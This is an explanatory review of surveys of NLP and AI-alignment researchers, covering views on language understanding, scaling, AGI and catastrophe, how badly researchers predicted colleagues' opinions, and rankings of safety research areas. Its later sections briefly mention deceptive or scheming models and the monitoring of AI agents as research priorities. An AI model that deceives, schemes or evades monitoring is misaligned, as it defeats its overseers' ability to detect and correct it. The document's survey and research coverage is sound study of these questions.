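Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in linguistics or cognitive science from the previous 50 years. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed to owe those fields little beyond loose notions of neurons, attention and tokens, which all predate that period. This expectation may partly reflect hope. Eighty-two percent wanted NLP researchers to give more priority to insights from neighbouring disciplines, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this could be wishful thinking by people who do not know how to get useful results from those disciplines.

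### Whether models can understand language

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites the 51 percent result as evidence of a stark division among researchers. It gives the number of respondents as 480, but the percentage comes from the 327 respondents in the target population.

People who credit language models with understanding point mainly to what the models can do. On standard tests of reading and inference, PaLM often did as well as people or better. Some also argue that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Their opponents reply that a model trained on text learns the form of language without its meaning. It can use the word "tickle" correctly, for example, without ever having felt a tickle. On this view, people who see understanding in a fluent program are repeating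 the mistake of those who thought that ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, understood them.

Good test results do not settle whether a model understands language, because it can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. The language model BERT came close to human performance. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped give away the correct answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

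Concerns of this kind may explain why only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. This is 15 points below the share who thought that a text-only model could understand language, so some respondents must believe that a model can learn something from text that no text-only test can detect.

Agreement rose by 16 points when the statement covered models that also learn from images, sensors or other sources, though a third of respondents still disagreed. Those who changed their answer apparently disagreed at first because text-only models have no contact with the world beyond text.

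### Leaving the key terms undefined

Michael and colleagues left "understand" and "AGI" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definitions they thought the research community should adopt. They reasoned that some people would object to any definition, and that the proper meaning of the words was part of the dispute. For example, a definition of understanding that required bodily experience would have decided the question about text-only models in advance.

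Many respondents said they would have preferred a definition of "understand", though only 3 to 5 percent called any of the statements about understanding ill-posed. Without a definition, the even split is hard to interpret. Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that language models have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. A respondent who believed this could agree with the statement because it allowed any "non-trivial sense" of the word, or disagree because they thought the word should apply only to something more like human understanding. Two such respondents could give opposite answers even though they expected the same behaviour from a model.

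The results on AGI have the same weakness. Someone who takes AGI to mean a system that can do most office work could see large language models as a major step towards it, while someone who imagines a mind that surpasses people at everything might not. Still, 74 percent of those who thought AGI should be a priority also thought that recent work had brought it significantly closer, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Twenty-three percent of respondents did not think AGI should be a priority but still considered change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution plausible.

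Asking for respondents' own definitions was a reasonable way to learn how NLP researchers talk about these subjects, but the organisers would have had to name specific abilities to learn what respondents expected machines to do.

### Differences by region and gender

Sixty-one percent of respondents in the United States thought that a text-only model could understand language, but only 31 percent of those in Europe did. The overall majority of 51 percent may therefore depend on how many Americans answered. Weighting each region's answers by its share of ACL membership would lower agreement to about 46 percent, in a rough calculation that treats everyone outside the United States and Europe as a single group. Michael and colleagues chose not to make such corrections, partly because they had so few respondents from Asia that giving those answers more weight would mostly have amplified noise.

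Men and women also differed:

| Statement | Men who agree | Women who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic structure is necessary for some important problems | 42% | 65% |
| Some text-only model could understand language | 58% | 37% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 43% | 21% |

Women were also more likely to think an AI catastrophe plausible (46 percent, compared with 36 percent of all respondents), as were people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53 percent). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons. The gaps could have other causes, such as differences in training or research topic.

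None of these traits predicts an individual's view well. The correlation between living in the United States and agreeing about text-only models was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Despite the 30-point gap, almost four in ten Americans who took a side disagreed, and three in ten Europeans agreed.

### Optimism alongside fear of catastrophe

Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought that future NLP research would have a net positive effect on the world. Twenty-three percent held this view and also thought an AI catastrophe plausible, which Michael and colleagues say is perhaps surprising.

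The totals made an overlap of about that size unavoidable. Out of every 100 people who took a side, 87 were optimists and 13 were pessimists. Even if all 13 pessimists had been among the 36 who considered a catastrophe plausible, the other 23 would have had to be optimists. Pessimists were still more likely to consider a catastrophe plausible, with 60 percent holding that view compared with 32 percent of optimists.

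Researchers can hold both opinions without contradiction. Michael and colleagues mention that some may call even a small chance of catastrophe plausible and still expect a good outcome, while others may think the risk is substantial but outweighed by the possible benefits. The two statements also covered different fields. One was about NLP research and the other about AI and machine learning in general, so a researcher could believe that translation software does good and also fear automated weapons.

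### "Plausible" and "all-out nuclear war"

The catastrophe statement set a low bar for probability and a high one for severity. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that "plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely, and that the difference is enormous for a global catastrophe. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues therefore believe that 36 percent understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI.

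They are probably right about harm in general, but the high bar for severity and the low bar for likelihood do not cancel out. The severe comparison excluded people who were worried about smaller disasters, while the word "plausible" included people who thought a disaster very unlikely. The answers do not show how many people were in each group. The 36 percent is a share of respondents, so it cannot be compared with the median probability estimates of 10 to 30 percent in the polls of existential-risk researchers.

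Respondents also had different events in mind. Some found the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous, since nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought that a system with only a minor role, such as supplying one warning signal among many, could make a disastrous mistake during an international crisis. Several objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI", because people choose the training data, design the system and decide where to use it. A respondent who held this view might reject the statement but fear the same accident that led someone else to agree with it.

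Most respondents probably spent little time on such distinctions. The organisers expected the survey to take about 20 minutes, which allows less than 20 seconds for each of the 32 statements and 32 predictions. Michael and colleagues suspect that some people replaced a hard question with an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. For example, a respondent might have considered whether AI would soon make the world very different, instead of comparing its effects with those of the Industrial Revolution.

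### Why the organisers kept strong wording

Strongly worded statements can influence answers, for instance by making a disputed assumption seem normal. The organisers could have prepared two opposite versions of each statement and shown respondents one at random. They decided against this because it would have complicated the analysis and simple statements made it easy to ask for predictions about colleagues. They also argued that the field's actual disagreements are about strong opinions.

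Another argument was that the direction of a statement matters, because the people who would attack the claim that scaling will solve everything are not necessarily the people who would defend the claim that it won't. This is a good reason to word statements carefully, but it is also a reason to test both versions, since a survey that includes only one cannot show whether respondents react differently to the two.

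Michael and colleagues conclude that the answers probably reflect both belief and signalling. Some respondents may have agreed with a statement because they recognised it as the slogan of a camp they supported, or disagreed because they thought the accepted view needed challenging. This would most affect the statements on scaling and AGI, since both were already associated with well-known camps.

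### How the wording changed in later reports

The charts in the published results carried short labels, such as "LMs understand language" (LMs are language models) and "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents saw only the full statements, as Michael and colleagues noted in their first write-up. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reproduced the results under the short labels. It reported that 51 percent agreed that language models understand language, but respondents had judged only whether some model could do so, given enough data and computing power.

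News coverage then drew on the Stanford version. Bove's (2023) Fortune article, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, omitted the word "plausible" and described the respondents as researchers surveyed by Stanford. The South African news site IT-Online, using material from the privacy software company Atlas VPN, reported that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believed that AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. The organisers had not asked respondents whether they expected one.

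## What NLP researchers got wrong about their colleagues' opinions

The NLP Community Metasurvey asked respondents for their own views and for predictions of how their colleagues would answer. Many of the predictions were far off. The worst error was about scaling. Respondents predicted that nearly half the field thought scaling up existing techniques would solve any important NLP problem, but only 17 percent of them thought so themselves.

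### How the predictions worked

Respondents gave their own views on a block of three to eight related statements, then predicted what share of the target population would choose "agree" or "weakly agree" for each one. They picked one of five bands: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 percent. They could skip a prediction, but the organisers encouraged them to guess.

Michael and colleagues then treated each band as its midpoint, so that 0–20 percent counted as 10, 20–40 percent as 30, and so on. If three respondents chose 20–40, four chose 40–60 and three chose 60–80, the average prediction would be

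(3 × 30 + 4 × 50 + 3 × 70) / 10 = 50 percent.

The last step was to compare this average with the share of respondents who actually agreed, leaving out those who had not taken a side.

The method is coarse, so a gap of less than ten points between predicted and actual agreement may reflect only the width of the bands. For example, if 61 percent agree with a statement and every respondent correctly picks 60–80, the average prediction is 70 percent, nine points too high.

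### Hits and misses

| Statement, shortened | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
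| Expert-designed inductive biases will be necessary | 37% | 51% |
| Some text-only model could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| AGI should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| An AI catastrophe this century is plausible | 37% | 36% |

Across the 32 statements, the average prediction was off by about 12 points, and by 15 or more on 12 of them. Only 11 percent of respondents chose the correct band for the statement about other disciplines.

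Respondents usually overestimated how divided the field was. On 23 of the 32 statements, actual opinion was more lopsided than the average prediction. The main exceptions were the statements on inductive biases, linguistic structure and research on explainable models, where respondents expected a clear majority but the field was evenly split.

Michael and colleagues describe AGI and language understanding as known controversies because the average predictions for both were within two points of the result. That is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because people who don't know their colleagues' views tend to guess near the middle, and the results for these statements were near the middle. Predictions on the catastrophe statement are better evidence, since the correct answer was well below half. But an average can be accurate even when many individual guesses are poor. Respondents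 predicted on average that 35 percent would favour government regulation of NLP, close to the actual 41 percent, yet 31 percent of them had chosen the lowest band.

People who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 15 or so who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5. The difference is small and the first group tiny, so this is weak evidence that confidence makes people worse at predicting. Both groups did worse than if they had chosen 40–60 percent for every statement, which would have given an average error of about 17 points, measured from the midpoint of that range.

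Respondents also ranked five possible sources of the next decade's most influential advances by how popular they expected each to be. They underrated the most popular answer, new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. A third of respondents chose it, but only 12 percent expected it to come first. A fifth of respondents had put "other" at the top, probably because they had numbered the list backwards, so the organisers reversed their rankings.

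### Loud minorities and visible work

Researchers learn what their field thinks from talks, panels, papers and social media, where some opinions get more space than others. Michael and colleagues suggest that a vocal minority may have distorted several of the predictions. For instance, people who opposed restrictions on circulating papers during anonymous review argued forcefully on Twitter. Respondents expected only 51 percent of the field to support such restrictions, but 63 percent did. Respondents also underestimated by 16 percentage points how many colleagues expected NLP to do good in future, perhaps because pessimists were more vocal than optimists.

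Companies were also drawing attention to scaling by publishing impressive results with very large models. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) found in *The Elephant in the Room* that industry's presence in NLP research grew by 180 percent between 2017 and 2022. Researchers who kept seeing large models in the news could easily have mistaken the prominence of this work for widespread belief in the theory behind it. Respondents to the metasurvey were not asked what they had based their predictions on, so this is only a plausible guess.

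Many of the 83 percent of respondents who rejected the scaling statement must have thought that their colleagues supported it. If they had simply assumed that everyone agreed with them, they would have predicted little support for the statement.

The choice of statements may have enlarged the errors too. The organisers favoured opinions whose holders seemed to see themselves as a minority or to take agreement for granted, and support for such opinions may be harder to judge. One organiser adds, in the comments under their forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, that pilot testers often pushed the organisers towards wording that people would see as controversial. Such wording encourages people to predict support near 50 percent.

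Respondents may also have read the scaling statement differently when they went on to predict their colleagues' answers. They had reason to notice that it covered "any important" problem when giving their own view, but they may have made their predictions by thinking only of a familiar pro-scaling camp and estimating its size. Michael and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because ambiguities should affect answers and predictions equally. That argument fails if people read more carefully when speaking for themselves.

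### Was the sample wrong instead?

There is a rival explanation, in which respondents described the field correctly and the survey reached an unusual part of it. If 47 percent of the target population of 6,323 really agreed with the scaling statement, there would be about 2,972 supporters. About 56 of them were among the 327 respondents, which leaves 2,916 among the 5,996 people who did not answer:

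2,916 / 5,996 ≈ 49 percent.

Non-respondents would have to support the statement at nearly three times the rate of respondents. That is arithmetically possible, but its plausibility depends on whether any known bias in the sample is large enough to produce such a gap.

The shortage of respondents from Asia and the Pacific does not fully explain why researchers overestimated support for the statement. That region is home to 26 percent of ACL members. Even if every researcher there agreed with the statement, along with 17 percent of researchers elsewhere, overall support would reach only about 39 percent.

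The shortage of industry researchers in the survey is a more serious concern. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured a field with many more industry researchers than the survey reached, which could have affected their predictions, particularly about scaling. The published figures allow a check on two other statements. Eighty-five percent of academics and 68 percent of industry researchers wanted more use of other disciplines, so even the industry figure is well above the predicted 53 percent. Eighty-two percent of academics said that private firms have too much influence, compared with 58 percent of industry researchers, so the predicted 61 percent would be correct only if nearly nine tenths of the field worked in industry.

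These checks assume that, within both academia and industry, the researchers who answered think like those who did not. But critics of scaling may have been keener to take part wherever they worked, and reweighting by region or job could not detect that. Sampling may well account for some of the 30-point gap, but only a very strong bias of this kind could account for all of it.

Philosophers also misjudged their colleagues' opinions in a 2009 survey with a much better sample, so specialists can evidently make such errors even when the sample is good. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 47 percent of the target group answered. Respondents predicted an even split on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, but 71 percent of those who took a side thought there was.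 According to *What Philosophers Believe*, a fuller analysis of the same survey, individual predictions were off by about 15 points on average, and correcting for differences in response rates changed the main results by less than one point. The philosophers also underestimated most majorities, and slightly underestimated support for their own views.

Experts sometimes predict their colleagues' opinions fairly accurately. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked specialists to estimate what percentage of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created, and then to predict their peers' median estimate. Experts in philosophy and the sciences predicted 61.7 percent when the median was 66, and experts in AI research and policy predicted 53.9 percent when it was 57.5. This task was perhaps easier because few of them are likely to have encountered a public argument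 on the subject that could mislead them. Also, when everyone in a group assumes that their peers think as they do, the group's average prediction will usually be about right.

If the gap on scaling is real, it may even be evidence of who is right. Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 that, when only a well-informed minority knows the answer to a factual question, the best choice is the answer that is more popular than people predicted. On the scaling statement, that answer is "disagree", which 83 percent chose, compared with a prediction of about 53 percent. But the method has had mixed results in forecasting, and Michael and colleagues decline to treat surprisingly popular answers as true.

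### Which opinions go together

Respondents may have overestimated support for scaling because they pictured the field as two camps, one for it and one against. Michael and colleagues calculated correlations between responses to different statements to measure how closely opinions were linked. A negative correlation means that people who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with the other.

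| Pair of statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Too much focus on scale; private firms have too much influence | +0.43 |
| A text-only model could understand language; recent work is a step towards AGI | +0.42 |
| A text-only model could understand language; scaling will be enough | +0.30 |
| A text-only model could understand language; too much focus on scale | −0.35 |
| A text-only model could understand language; linguistic structure is necessary | −0.38 |

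The pattern suggests that the answers partly reflect a general optimism or pessimism about language models. The link between scale and private firms also suggests that some objections to scaling are really objections to the companies that can afford it. But the correlations are moderate at best. With a correlation of 0.43, one answer accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis to examine all the answers together. They turned each answer into a number, from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree", with 0 for people who opted out. Adding personal details such as region and career stage gave 101 numbers per respondent. The first component is the weighted combination of these numbers on which respondents differ most, and each later component is the combination that captures the most remaining difference. Each component accounts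 for a share of the variance, which is the total amount of difference among respondents. If the field consisted of two camps that gave opposite answers to every statement, the first component would account for nearly all the variance in opinion.

The component that Michael and colleagues labelled "scaling maximalism" accounted for 11.7 percent of the variance. People at one end of it tended to think that models can understand language, that the field does not focus too much on scale, that linguistic structure is unnecessary and that the carbon footprint of large models is not a major concern. The statement that scaling will be enough is not among the five most closely tied to this component, perhaps because so few people agreed with it that it did little to distinguish respondents.

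The second component explained 5.5 percent of the variance and combined concern about misuse and carbon emissions with the belief that AGI is important and getting closer. The third explained 5.2 percent and linked the belief that catastrophe is plausible with doubts about the value of NLP research. Fear of catastrophe was therefore partly separate from views on scaling. Explaining 80 percent of the variance required 34 components.

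Including personal details probably lowered the first component's share of the variation somewhat, since where people live has little to do with their opinions. Even so, 11.7 percent is far too low to indicate two distinct camps. Opinions were correlated, but someone who knew a colleague's view on language understanding would often have guessed wrong about their view on scaling.

### Acting on a false picture

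Michael and colleagues quote Bourget and Chalmers's suggestion that a field's received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think". Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for the general case, in which many members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993), in which Princeton undergraduates were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student to be. In one part of the study, 94 students gave their own attitude to a ban on beer kegs and their impression of other students' attitudes. Those who thought their opinion differed from that of other students were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated from the university.

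Misjudging colleagues' opinions could also make an open scientific question look settled. Half of the NLP respondents thought that linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but respondents predicted that only 38 percent of the field would say so. A doctoral student who shares this view but believes that most reviewers reject it might pick a safer topic, as Michael and colleagues fear early-career researchers may do, and write papers that take the supposed majority view for granted. If others who share the student's view do the same, the published literature will contain few signs of doubt, and the next student who reads it will have even more reason to think the question is settled.

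## Whether alignment research is on track: researchers' answers since 2024

In early 2024 the software company AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether their field was on course to solve alignment, and most thought it was not. A year later, a team led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers which kinds of technical safety work most deserved more funding. All but one rated at least one research area as both important and ready for progress. These answers may not conflict, since the first survey asked about the field as a whole and the second about individual research areas.

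### Who answered AE Studio

AE Studio recruited through posts on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. According to an update to AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, this survey and related ones had raised about $10,000 by 9 March, and the company had stopped donating for new responses.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. About 80 percent were receiving funding for their work, 75 percent had done it for more than a year, and 18 percent were helping to lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women almost nine to one. Those who named an employer came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but none named Google DeepMind or MIRI.

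One commenter, who gave up on the questionnaire partway through, expected senior researchers to ignore it because it was long, included personality tests and came from a company few people in the field knew. The commenter therefore expected the results to describe a junior, less involved group. AE Studio pointed to the respondents' funding and employers, and added that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work was a good rate. This is evidence that real researchers took part, but it doesn't settle whether the most senior ones did. The donations may also have attracted people on the edge of the field. Of the 93 that AE Studio made for this survey, 37 went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One participant who had heard about the survey through the camp took part largely for the donation and was not sure of qualifying as an alignment researcher.

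### Progress, coverage and a pause

Respondents used a five-point scale to judge the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also tended to disagree that current research covers the plausible approaches well.

The statement on progress doesn't define AGI or what would count as a solution. Someone could disagree with it because AGI seems close, or because nobody seems to have a workable plan, however much time remains. These two concerns call for different remedies.

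More than 60 percent of respondents supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A reader who filtered the public data found support of about 55 percent among respondents who had published a paper and about 75 percent among those who had not, so the size of the majority depends on who counts as a researcher.

AE Studio has a declared interest in the results because it works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. It concludes from the survey that such approaches deserve more support. The answers on coverage partly support that conclusion, although they do not show which approaches are missing or whether they would work. The answers on progress support it much less, because a respondent who thinks the field is behind might want more money for existing work or, as the support for a pause suggests, more time. AE Studio adds that respondents' written comments repeatedly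 mentioned the need for additional approaches, but one of its three open questions asked what, if anything, the field neglects, which invited such comments.

Because the company had strong views, it had a language model summarise the written comments, and it published the comments in full. It also released the anonymised answers and its analysis code in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so sceptics can check the results.

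### Which kinds of research looked promising

AE Studio also asked how promising various research agendas were, using the categories of an existing overview of the field. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability most promising. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. Methods of shaping or controlling models, such as fine-tuning or removing deceptive tendencies, ranked next, followed by plans to have AI systems do the alignment work. Theory, including provably safe designs, ranked last.

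AE Studio's own projects would mostly fall under theory, which ranked low in the survey. The company suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. It also suspects that the field has settled on work that is better than the nearest alternatives but not the best available. The survey had no question about prestige, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

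The ranking is probably not a result of how AE Studio recruited its respondents. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, commented that applicants and prospective mentors for its summer 2024 round had ranked the agendas similarly. Some of them may also have taken the survey, though, since 26 respondents chose MATS to receive their donation.

### Predictions about colleagues

Like the NLP Community Metasurvey, AE Studio's survey asked respondents what their colleagues believed. Respondents predicted the ranking of agendas accurately but misjudged their colleagues' views on several other questions.

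| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they expected of colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Would generally expect it |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Would have little hope |
| Whether advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research exclude each other | Mostly said no | Would mostly say yes |
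| Making alignment a more multidisciplinary field | More than 55% in favour | Would be lukewarm |

The method is less exact than the NLP survey's percentage bands, because respondents chose one point on the scale for what the community "as a whole" believed. A respondent who thought that 45 percent of colleagues expected AGI within five years could not say so. AE Studio suggests that a better tool would let people predict the whole distribution.

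Still, researchers misjudged which way the field leaned on timelines and capabilities, so coarse measurement probably doesn't fully explain their errors. Agendas may be easier to predict because researchers can see who is hiring and what colleagues publish. It is harder to see how hopeful colleagues are and when they expect AGI, and those who think it is very close have more reason to talk about it. NLP researchers similarly overestimated support for the prominent view that scaling would be enough.

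The question on capabilities concerns an old worry that safety research may help developers build more powerful systems. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), AE Studio's separate report on this group, includes a second statement, that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability of also advancing capabilities". Respondents generally rejected that too. Berg and colleagues infer that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work speeds them up little. The survey did not test this explanation, and two respondents complained that the questions were unclear.

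### Reasons given in interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* offers another explanation. Its author, Euan McLean, interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research would do most to reduce existential risk, and whether it could backfire by speeding up AI. Participants often rejected the second question, because almost any useful safety research can also help capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought work that greatly improves people's ability to understand and control AI is worth doing even if it speeds up progress. Someone who held this view would reject both of AE Studio's statements, no matter how much the work sped up AI.

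McLean chose participants for variety of opinion, background and seniority, and partly for how easy they were to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which matters because several participants criticised MIRI's work. The interviews did not all cover the same topics, so if six people favoured something, the other eleven did not necessarily oppose it.

Six participants recommended mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, and two opposed it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered it essential for ruling out deception. He argued that developers cannot tell whether a change in training has made a deceptive model more or less likely unless they look inside the model.

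Four participants favoured "black box" evaluations, which study only a model's outward behaviour. Cotra argued that these could get up to 85 percent of what is needed, and that interpretability might get to 100 percent after some breakthroughs, but there might not be time for them. AE Studio's ranking places the two kinds of work together at the top, while the interview participants disagreed about how to divide effort between them. Some later evidence supports Cotra's caution about interpretability. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes negative results from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into understandable parts, and gives research on them a lower priority.

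The interviews also help explain why theory ranked last. Nine participants thought the case for AI risk had relied too heavily on abstract argument, and four made a similar complaint about research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that purely theoretical projects had not worked well in the past and expected the same of current ones. Hubinger defended the earlier work, saying that researchers had no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time, but agreed that the best work is now empirical. Researchers who disagree about the value of past theory could therefore give AE Studio the same answer about what to do next.

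Eight participants found the field too insular, which is consistent with AE Studio's survey, where a majority favored making it more multidisciplinary. Gillian Hadfield argued that technical researchers often treat human values as a fixed list that everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists see norms as something people produce by interacting with one another.

Support for a pause was lower in the interviews than in AE Studio's survey. Three participants wanted to slow AI development in some way. In a separate discussion of the field's mistakes, three named campaigning for a pause as a mistake, while one favoured a pause. Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies and thought researchers would need to try many. Someone who reasoned this way would give both majority answers in AE Studio's survey, that the field is not on track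 and that development should slow down.

Nora Belrose objected that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make the eventual jump in capabilities more abrupt and push development to places with looser rules. Alex Turner would have liked a slower natural pace but saw proposals for a pause as a panicked response to baseless fears. AE Studio combined pausing and dramatically slowing development in one statement, so readers can't tell from its figure how many people wanted a halt and how many only wanted a slower pace.

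### Scoring 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Expert Survey* to help funders choose among 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a broader field than alignment. The areas ranged from interpretability to the physical security of data centres.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers that exemplified an area on the list. Fifty-three of them, about 10 percent, took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. This produced 546 assessments, an average of about five for each area. The final ranking covers 76 areas and omits 29 that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy.

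Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

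An area's promise is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the highest possible score is 25. For the oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the calculation is

4.67 × 4.22 ≈ 19.7.

Multiplying the two ratings favours areas that do fairly well on both. Two ratings of 4 give a promise score of 16, while a 5 and a 3 give 15. The ratings measure agreement, not the size of a benefit. A respondent who was sure that an area would bring a modest but significant reduction in risk could answer 5, while one who thought it had an even chance of eliminating the risk might answer 3. The scores therefore rank areas only roughly, and a score of 20 does not mean that money would do twice as much good as in an area that scored 10.

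| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
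| Evaluating cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Measuring and evaluating groups of interacting AI systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Security of such groups | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 |

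Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. O'Brien and colleagues say that each of their 15 most promising areas averaged at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 averaged below 4 on tractability. Applying the rule strictly would replace those two with the areas ranked 16th and 19th.

Evaluations did well here, as they had with AE Studio's respondents, but interpretability had mixed results. Checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, studying the foundations of interpretability ranked 55th, and analyzing individual features and circuits inside networks ranked 60th. AE Studio's categories were too broad to show these differences.

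Theoretical work again ranked low. Formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets a specification, came 54th, and studies of why deep learning works took the last three places. The definition of tractability put such work at a disadvantage, since mathematical theory rarely produces measurable advances within two years. But this cannot fully explain the low rankings, because the bottom three areas also averaged only 2 to 2.67 on importance, which had no time limit.

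A research area can also score low on promise because it needs more money. Access control, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft, scored 4.75 on importance but 2.75 on tractability. Respondents doubted that $10 million would buy significant progress in two years, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for such work.

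### Where respondents agreed and disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by variance, the square of the standard deviation. For each area they averaged the variances of the two ratings.

| Strongest agreement | Variance | Strongest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 0.29 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 |
| Security of interacting AI systems | 0.34 | Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 |
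| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | Making hardware resistant to tampering | 1.95 |

Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, designs that allow formal guarantees about a system's behaviour, which is more than rated most areas. The average ratings were mildly favourable, at 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but some respondents must have thought highly of the work and others very little of it. The variance was 2.80, on a scale where 0 would mean full agreement and 4 would mean that half of a large group answered 1 and the other half 5.

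An agenda can rank low in AE Studio's ranking because almost everyone considers it a poor bet, or because a few people believe in it strongly and the rest do not. A funder might reasonably ignore the first kind but take a chance on the second. Feature and circuit analysis, a core activity of mechanistic interpretability, sharply divided its seven raters, much as interpretability had divided McLean's participants.

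The five areas of strongest agreement all averaged at least 4 on both questions. This is partly arithmetic, since an average close to the top of the scale leaves little room for answers to vary. But the importance ratings for hidden capabilities had very small variance even allowing for this, and they came from 16 people, the most for any area.

### Promising work in a field that is behind

Fifty-two of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders. It is weaker than it looks. Respondents rated about ten areas each, in fields they had chosen as their own. Suppose that someone has only a one-in-four chance of agreeing with both statements about any given area. The chance of doing so at least once in ten tries is still

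1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94 percent.

Almost anyone who had built a career in one of these fields could be expected to pass that test unless they were very pessimistic.

Even taken at face value, the result is compatible with AE Studio's. O'Brien and colleagues asked about significant advances in a single area, whereas AE Studio asked whether the field would solve alignment before AGI. AE Studio's respondents doubted that it would, but they were fairly hopeful about making significant progress.

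The scores for individual areas make the fit closer. The areas with the highest promise are mostly ways to forecast, measure or monitor dangerous behaviour. Methods intended to make very capable systems trustworthy did less well, mainly because of their tractability:

| Method | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
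| Debate (models criticise each other's reasoning and people judge) | 4.10 | 3.50 |
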